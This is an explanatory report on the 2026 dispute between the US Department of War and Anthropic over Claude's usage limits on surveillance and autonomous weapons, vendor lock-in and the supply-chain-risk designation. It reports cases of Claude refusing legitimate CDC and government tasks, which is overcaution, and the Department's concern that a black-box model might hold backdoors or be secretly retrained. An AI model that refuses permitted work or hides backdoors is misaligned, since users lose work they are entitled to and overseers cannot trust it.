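# Military dependence on a single frontier AI vendor, and who holds the leverage over usage limits

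## How the US military came to rely on one AI model

Between 2024 and early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) came to depend on one AI model, Claude, for its classified work. Claude's developer is Anthropic, a San Francisco company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. In February 2026 the two sides fell out because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and spent about seven months removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued, and its case in the federal appeals court in Washington was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

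The general question behind the dispute is whether an AI developer can credibly maintain limits on how a defence customer uses its model. A limit is credible if the developer will keep it even when doing so harms its own interests, and if the customer expects it to.

The two sides agree on most of the history. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026). Much of the rest comes from Anthropic's filings and from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, so it deserves more caution.

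### How a model reaches a classified network

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and answers users' requests, or prompts. With access to tools, it can also write and run code, look up information and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

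Analysts working with secret data cannot reach such a model over the internet, as civilians do, because classified networks are separate from the public internet. The model has to be installed on those networks, which involves four parties. The developer trains the model and supplies a finished copy. A cloud company hosts that copy on servers cleared for classified information. A contractor called an integrator builds the model into a system that analysts can use and sells that system to the military. The Department tests the result and approves it.

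In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement in which Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud. Palantir, a data analytics company with many government customers, put Claude inside its AI Platform, in an environment that the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at Impact Level 6. According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, systems at that level can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret. Claude also went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, the platform on which the military organises intelligence and other data.

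Every new Claude model must be tested before anyone uses it in operations. The district court found that the cloud providers and the Department run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but does not perform or supervise the tests.

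Once delivered, the model does not learn or drift as people use it. Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts, alter the installed model, shut it down, or patch it as a software company patches a program. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which goes through the tests again. Its direct control therefore more or less ends at delivery, though it can shape the model beforehand through training and write terms into a contract.

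### Why Claude got there first

According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company started in 2023 to build the cloud partnerships and seek the security approvals that federal work requires. Intelligence and defence agencies were using Claude by 2024. In an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals judges described the Department of War's use of Claude that year as connected with "various military operations".

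In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users and announced publicly that June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models refuse less often when given classified material and are better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to national security agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could run in top secret environments, a step above the Palantir arrangement of the previous year.

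The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which a firm needs to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for the most sensitive tiers of unclassified cloud work (FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5). Anthropic's limits on use were in force throughout, and the district court found that the Department had not treated them as a security risk in that period. The court also found that the Department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

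In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. It was an "other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* describes as flexible but binding, and exempt from some ordinary contracting rules. This was Anthropic's first direct agreement with that office. Until then Claude had reached the Department through partners. On classified networks it still did, through Palantir's workflows and Amazon's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's announcement of the award.

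On paper, the Department had several suppliers. The CDAO, as the office is known, announced awards with the same $200 million ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day. But these awards were for developing prototypes and did not put the companies' models on classified networks. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the three companies' models were still running only on unclassified systems.

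The partnership with Palantir explains a good part of the gap. Palantir already had approval for classified work, which put Anthropic a step ahead of its rivals, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies that had mastered federal contracting rules had an advantage in selling AI to the government. Anthropic in effect gained that advantage through Palantir while its own vetting took a year and a half.

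The rivals had their own reasons to move slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and the Department wanted that agreement to permit every lawful use. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's worries, according to people familiar with the matter. Google was also wary because of its experience with Project Maven, an earlier effort to analyse drone footage with AI, from which it withdrew in 2018 after a revolt among its engineers.

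Quality may have mattered too. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior administration official who conceded that the other companies "are just behind" in specialised government applications. Despite the anonymity, the concession carries some weight because the official was threatening to drop Anthropic at the time and had reason to play down its lead.

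Claude's exclusivity ended as the dispute reached a crisis. On February 23, 2026, xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, and OpenAI soon made its own deal. By then, the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations and other work, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported that defence staff favoured Claude Gov for its ease of use.

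Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. He said any single model might fall behind the frontier and leave troops with a worse tool (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

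### What the usage policy allowed and what it forbade

A usage limit is a term in a developer's policy or contract that forbids certain uses of its model. Anthropic's terms for the Department contained far fewer of these limits than its policy for ordinary customers does. By January 2026, those terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

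On classified systems, Anthropic's limits applied to the Department through its contractors, because the companies that ran the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's policy. Michael acknowledged this in March 2026, when he wrote of the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

Two uses stayed off limits throughout, and one was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei said that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and that its objection was to mass surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Anthropic therefore meant this limit to cover some conduct that is legal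 today, so a promise to obey the law would not replace it.

The other forbidden use was fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement. Amodei accepted partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to improve their reliability and that the Department had not accepted. This objection could lapse as the technology improves, while the objection to surveillance would grow stronger because better models would make surveillance more effective.

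Officials found both limits too vague. The senior official who spoke to Axios saw a considerable grey area in what each would cover, and thought it unworkable to negotiate individual cases with a supplier or to have Claude block a task without warning. The Department also said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but would accept only the limits of US law. The dispute was therefore about who should decide which uses to allow, rather than about a planned operation.

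### The dispute up to February 27, 2026

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the Department and its contractors use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

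The clause would have made little practical difference on an unclassified portal, where, one person told Axios, people want help with their PowerPoint slides. But later in 2025, according to Anthropic, the Department extended the demand to every present and future deployment of Claude. That included the classified systems, where Claude was already in use under the existing terms.

Amodei and Michael negotiated from December 4, 2025 and exchanged drafts into March. In a later declaration to the court, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying on the first day that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He took this as a claim to a role in approving operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself. The two accounts can both be right, because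 a company that offers exceptions on request has not asked to approve missions in general, but a commander who needs an exception still has to wait for Anthropic's answer.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A concession to Anthropic would now have been an exception to an industry-wide rule. Amodei replied on January 15 with detailed proposed guardrails. He presented them as based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and said he did not want to second-guess how the Department conducted operations. He also offered more than once to help the Department move from Claude to another supplier if it preferred.

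Both sides had aired their views in public since January, and in February they began arguing about a military operation. US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed any specific operation with the Department, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a similar remark to a software vendor. What the executive meant remains unclear. Both sides accept that Amodei told the Department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

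One official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Another promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing the Department to disentangle itself from the model.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or it might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

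Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, that it preferred to keep serving the Department with the two limits in place, and that it would help with a smooth handover if the Department chose otherwise. Anthropic told O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, that it was not walking away from the talks. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, with hours left on Friday, the company was still rejecting what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer.

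### Lock-in, and three ways to hold a limit

Officials who spoke of disruption were describing vendor lock-in, which is a customer's inability to change supplier without large cost, delay or loss of function. A switching cost is everything the customer must spend or give up to switch. When a model on a classified network is replaced, a cloud company has to host the new one in an accredited environment, the integrator has to rework its tools around a model that behaves differently, the Department has to test everything again, and staff have to change their habits. Some work slows or stops during the change.

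Until late February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model available on the Department's classified systems. The Department was also locked in, because its tools and workflows ran on Claude. The xAI agreement began to provide an alternative, but it did not move those tools and workflows off Claude.

As for the developer, it can "hold" a usage limit in three senses.

A vendor can refuse to sign a contract that lacks the limit. Anthropic did this on February 26, despite two threats and the risk of losing an agreement worth up to $200 million. Refusing requires no technology or cooperation from the customer, but the vendor must be willing to accept the loss. It is less clear whether the Department expected Anthropic to refuse. An ultimatum makes sense if the side issuing it thinks the other may give way, or if it wants a public reason to end the relationship.

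A military customer may keep to a contract's limits even when nobody outside can check, because it has lawyers, commanders and rules of its own. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had never hindered the military's use of Claude, and the Department said it had no interest in the prohibited uses. These statements are consistent with compliance but do not prove it.

Usage limits can also be enforced by detecting a breach and stopping it. Sources who spoke to Axios in February 2026 disagreed on whether Anthropic could see enough of the Department's activity to know if its policy was being followed. The district court's findings support those who doubted it could. The limits on the Department's work were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and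 the mechanism that produces them cannot intervene. A model can still decline a task because of its training, as the commercial version of Claude did in 2025 when it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Those refusals blocked legitimate work, and Anthropic and its partners began to remove them.

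## The case that a supplier should have no say over lawful military use

The Department objected more to a supplier setting any limits at all than to the two limits Anthropic set. According to Fortune (2026), Michael held that an AI company cannot sell to the Department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

Officials and their supporters defended this position by appealing to accountability, continuity and trust. Their statements often combine these arguments, but the arguments justify different responses to a company that refuses.

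### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth set out the rule in a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Most of it is about speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend). He also launched seven projects. One would develop AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another would give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models through GenAI.mil.

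On the fifth page, Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same paragraph, he rejected models with ideological "tuning". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Department contract for AI services.

That wording covers contracts with integrators and cloud companies as well as developers, which matters because Anthropic's limits reached the Department's classified systems through its contractors. Hegseth allowed no exceptions and gave almost no reasons. The fuller reasoning came after the talks with Anthropic had gone wrong.

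In the memorandum, Hegseth also called for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He told program managers to build AI systems from replaceable parts, with interfaces documented well enough for an outside company to connect its product without the prime contractor's help.

### Accountability

In a democracy, voters can remove the people who decide how the country fights, or at least the people who appointed them, but not the chief executive of a software company. President Trump wrote on February 27 that such decisions belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth contrasted them with "unelected tech executives".

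Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, made the same argument. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot expect the benefits of a place inside military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He was on the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court in Washington, while fifteen supported Anthropic.

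This argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are excellent policy, because the public would still have no remedy if the company's next set of limits were foolish, or if another supplier objected to a particular war or ally. A military with ten suppliers might have to follow ten sets of private rules. Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance is more open to this criticism than its other limit, because the company meant it to cover some conduct that Congress has left legal.

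Amodei accepted the premise, writing in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In March he said that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). The distinction works for most of what the military does with Claude, but less well for autonomous weapons, where a rule about a category of use also determines how a commander can conduct a particular operation.

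The Department answered that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael had written in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto". That four-page memorandum contains the Department's whole written rationale for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

A veto normally stops an action that someone else has decided on. Anthropic could only withhold one tool, and the Department could still carry out the same task with another model or without one. But withholding a tool comes closer to a veto when there are fewer alternatives, and until late February the Department had no alternative model on its classified networks.

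### Continuity

A force that trains and plans around a tool has to know that the tool will work once the fighting starts. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports that Michael described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. Thayer argues that if a vendor can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, operations are at risk even if the vendor has no intention of sabotaging them.

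Michael's main evidence was the meeting of December 4, 2025. In his March memorandum he wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later told the court that he was referring to the remark about real-time calls for exceptions.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) probably describes the same conversation. Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

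The hypothetical suits the Department's case well. Missile defence leaves very little time for human decisions, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons could do more harm there than anywhere else, and phoning a supplier would be less help.

Anthropic says it never sought a role in operations. Amodei wrote in February that the company had not objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Judge Lin of the Northern District of California supported this account, finding that the company sought no say over operations beyond its usage policy.

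Even so, a military cannot plan for war around an exception that a company might grant on the day. A written exception for missile defence, agreed in advance, would have dealt with Michael's example, and the two sides were still exchanging draft contract language three months later.

The Department also had cases of Claude refusing work. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote in September 2026 that restrictions built into the model had stopped it from performing government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

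The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals malicious or was unhappy with Anthropic's remedy. The incident is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. It is better evidence of a risk to continuity of government work, since the agency needed the supplier's help to do work that nobody had meant to block. But an "all lawful uses" term would not have prevented the refusals, because a legal right to use a model does not stop it from declining a task.

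### Trust

A buyer can take a truck apart or read an ordinary program's code, but nobody can yet tell from inspecting a large language model how it will behave in every situation. Testers try it on a sample of tasks, and its behaviour outside that sample depends on how the developer trained it.

Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of values, including individual privacy and political freedom. In a passage that the D.C. Circuit quoted, Amodei said the aim was to give Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer who cannot inspect the trained model has some reason to ask what the company wants.

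Michael went much further, writing that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways to control the model). Two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive when they heard the case in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

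In his memorandum, Michael described how a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. By his account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and then asserted an approval role. In the last weeks, it used the talks for its own publicity and grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, during active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude. The press statements and the questioning did not restrict anything the Department did, but Michael treated them as signs of what Anthropic might do later.

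The questioning was apparently the exchange with Palantir about the Maduro raid. Anthropic denied that this exchange had gone beyond routine technical matters. Judge Lin found that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify any step that Anthropic took to stop the use.

The appeals court's majority described what seems to be the same episode, but as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use. If so, both sides read the contract the same way, and the Department's remaining doubt was whether Anthropic would honor it. One ambiguous question is weak evidence for that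 doubt once the chief executive has said that the company had no objection.

The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. After undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now cited the risk that the company would secretly train a future version to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails.

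Judge Lin replied that many technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wished. The Department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so only Anthropic's attitude set it apart. Open disagreement is weak evidence of a secret plan, because a company that meant to subvert the Department's systems would have done better to sign the clause quietly and keep the contract.

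This reply leaves a milder worry, which is that a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a lawful intelligence task even though nobody at the company intended it to. Any developer that trains values into its models could cause such a failure without being hostile to the customer. The customer can protect itself by testing for these refusals and asking for a retrained model.

### What each argument would justify

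The accountability argument supports making the "any lawful use" clause a condition of purchase and walking away from a company that will not sign. Hardly anyone disputes the Department's right to do that. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lawfare observes that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

Once the company no longer supplies the military, it has no say over military use, so someone who cares only about accountability has no reason to punish it as well. That person might favour compelling the company to supply its model, if Congress has authorised that, because elected officials would then be making the choice.

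Concern for continuity justifies somewhat more, because a refusal inside a contractor's software can disrupt an operation as badly as one inside the Department's own. The Department therefore has reason to keep a restricted model out of the products its forces rely on. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that existing rules already appear to address risks from subcontractors.

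The same concern is a reason for notice periods, guaranteed handovers and the replaceable parts that Hegseth ordered in January. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude after Trump's announcement, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months. Anthropic called this a contradiction in its emergency motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The requirement makes sense as a way to maintain continuity, because removing Claude overnight would have caused the interruption the Department feared, but it makes much less sense if Claude was a system the Department couldn't inspect, controlled by a hostile supplier during a war.

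Only the trust argument, if sound, would justify excluding a company that was willing to sign. The government's lawyers accepted this when they wrote that the risk of secret alteration existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If they were right, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting Hegseth's ultimatum or signing a new contract. Yet Michael was still pursuing a contract on March 4, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

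To exclude Anthropic on this ground while keeping its rivals, the Department needed evidence that did not apply equally to them. It cited Anthropic's terms, the company's public tone, the refusals and the two conversations. Judge Lin thought this evidence inadequate under one statute, but the appeals court's majority thought it ample under another. The Department relies on testing each new model before use to address the risk that all developers share. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for those tests, whichever company supplies the model.

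## The case that a developer may limit what its model is used for

Anthropic tests its models too, and Amodei told Michael that the results were one reason not to let Claude run weapons without a human involved. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, that a supplier and a customer who disagree can stop working together, and that some uses would go against Anthropic's conscience. People who share none of Anthropic's politics can accept some of these arguments. A general might agree that the model isn't ready to run weapons on its own, and someone who thinks the weapons and surveillance limits are both foolish might still defend a company's right to set them.

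### Reliability

Large language models sometimes give answers their developers did not intend, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed this among the undisputed facts, and added that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. An analyst who asks Claude to summarise a report can check the summary before using it, but if Claude controls a weapon and mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher, a person would find the error only after the weapon had fired.

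In his emails, Amodei based his judgment on Claude's training and testing. In his February 26 statement, he wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk, and that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that "don't exist today".

A developer has seen its model fail in far more situations than any one customer has. Amodei's email of January 15 mentioned Claude's "edge cases", meaning unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. The Department's sample of test tasks is most likely to miss these cases. Anthropic was also pointing out weaknesses in its own product, which sellers seldom do.

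*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nearly 50 employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, agreed with Anthropic. They told the court that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", which suggests that the weakness is not limited to Claude.

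But a developer knows its model better than it knows the weapon. The Department knows the sensors, the rules for opening fire and the mistakes soldiers make under pressure. Amodei's statement gave no error rate for Claude or for the people it would replace. The developer's expertise also justifies a warning more easily than a ban, because a customer who has heard the warning might reasonably take the risk if the alternative is a missile strike. Anthropic had some reason to doubt a warning would be enough, because Hegseth had written in January that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

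The reliability argument supports a limit that varies by use better than a uniform one. Claude might be reliable enough to help intercept missiles, where few bystanders are at risk, long before it can pick out combatants on a crowded street. Michael left little room for such distinctions in emails that became public in June 2026. He called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that the Department drew no line between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

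Other critics thought the limit was too weak. Four rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude already leaves people too little time to judge whether a target is lawful. If they are right, requiring human involvement offers less protection than it seems to, because the human may approve targets without examining them properly.

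### The gap in surveillance law

Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology made the fullest version of this argument in the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Their best example is phone location data. Many smartphone apps record where the phone is, and data brokers collect and sell these records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, acknowledged in a January 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It keeps the American records in a separate database, which its staff can search with the approval of agency officials and without a court order. US Special Operations Command bought access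 to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else any of them has been.

The location records may not include names, but an analyst can identify a phone's owner by comparing the phone's usual locations at night and on weekdays with other records. That takes time, so an agency would do it only for a few suspects. A capable model could do it for every phone in the data and add browsing records and social media posts. If the search area included a protest or a mosque, the agency would have a list of the people who attended, with details about the rest of their lives. On the Department's reading of the law, no step would need a warrant.

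Defenders of the "all lawful uses" term reply that the law already forbids the surveillance people fear, and it does forbid some kinds. A commentator in Lawfare points out that targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal".

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications and computing companies, but not what it can buy from a broker. The Department holds that such purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main law on intelligence surveillance inside the United States. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a phone's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision narrow and says it does not address purchases. The agency is following that reading, though a court might eventually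 disagree.

The ACLU and CDT also distrust the word "lawful", because the executive branch often decides in secret what counts as lawful. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials had privately concluded that practically all of the records were relevant. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" agrees to interpretations like this one without seeing them.

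In 2022 an advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence conceded part of the argument when it wrote that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result. Axios (2026) likewise found that few laws limit what the government can do with AI.

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance is unclear, however. Filming road traffic from an aeroplane is literally mass surveillance, and the Lawfare commentator knew of no law against it. He asked whether Anthropic meant to forbid that as well, or only the bulk collection of Americans' communications. Press reports also suggested that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages that the government obtained without a warrant. The ACLU and CDT said this raised "important questions"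 about where the company had drawn its line. The limit may therefore have been narrower than some of Anthropic's allies wanted, but still too vague for the Department to follow with confidence.

A gap in the law does not by itself give a company the right to fill it. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* accepts that the law has fallen behind and concludes that lawmakers should revisit it. Anthropic maintained that it would not supply the tool in the meantime.

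### The freedom to refuse

The argument from freedom of contract does not depend on any view about weapons or surveillance. A company may set conditions on the sale of its product, and a customer who dislikes them may buy something else. Anthropic applied this principle to the Department as well as to itself. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it told the appeals court that the Department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its terms, and that the company had never challenged this. Amodei had written in February that it was the Department's prerogative to choose contractors who shared its vision.

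The history supports Anthropic here, because the Department was the side asking for new terms. It was entitled to ask, but it could hardly complain that Anthropic had suddenly imposed limits on a customer that already depended on Claude.

A seller of something critical arguably owes its customers more than an ordinary seller does. The law has long required railways and electricity companies to serve customers on reasonable terms, partly because those customers have no other supplier. The Department was in much the same position while Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks.

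A developer's most plausible duty in such a case is not to leave the customer stranded, and Amodei's repeated offers to help with a handover largely met it. In the February statement he promised to work to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions" during a transition, and said Claude would remain available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed. In March he wrote that the two sides had been discussing a smooth transition in case they could not agree, although Michael then said publicly that no negotiation was active, Fortune (2026) reported.

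A duty to keep supplying what a customer relies on does not obviously extend to new uses the contract had always excluded. Hegseth also weakened the objection when he told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors. Still, if no other model could do the job when it was needed, the Department would have lacked the tool even if Anthropic had helped with the handover as it offered to.

### Conscience and commercial interest

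Anthropic told the district court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its appeal to conscience therefore has some basis in its legal structure as well as in Amodei's convictions.

The argument from conscience does not depend on Claude making mistakes. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and worried that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagreed with it. The argument is weaker for the limit on weapons, because his moral objection there is mostly to supplying a model that he believes would, for now, kill the wrong people.

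Anthropic asked for more than a conscientious objector, who normally asks only to be excused. It asked to stay on condition that the Department not use its product for two purposes, which restricts the customer as well as the supplier. Such a request is easier to defend when the supplier has offered to leave, as Anthropic did. A limit is also more credible if the customer believes the supplier's objection is moral, because the customer then has less reason to expect a bigger contract to overcome it.

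Michael did not believe it, and wrote on X that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". His complaint that the company was seeking publicity deserves more attention. A reputation for caution helps sell AI to businesses and the public, and no developer wants to be associated with a massacre. Axios reported that Claude surged in popularity within days of the refusal.

The refusal was also expensive. Beyond the agreement worth up to $200 million, Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department, and it put its total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing over these losses, so it had a motive to estimate them high. But Amodei knew about the threat of a designation when he refused, so a purely commercial explanation has to assume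 either that he expected the publicity to be worth more than the losses or that he thought Hegseth was bluffing, which is plausible.

Michael also had a possible conflict of interest, since his financial disclosures show that he held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI, according to The Next Web. Because both sides have interests at stake, the claims that outsiders can check deserve the most weight. Engineers at rival companies supported Amodei on reliability, and the Department's own records support him on the purchase of data. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's moral objections are sincere only by watching what the company gives up.

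### Who backed Anthropic, and why

A large majority of the outside briefs in the appeals court supported Anthropic, but many of those who filed them objected only to the penalty, so the count overstates support for its usage limits.

The OpenAI and Google employees supported both limits. Fortune (2026) reported that workers at the two companies had also backed Amodei in an open letter the night before Hegseth's deadline and accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies. A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists also endorsed both limits, calling such boundaries "caution, not defiance". The ACLU and CDT supported limits on surveillance but did not address weapons in their brief.

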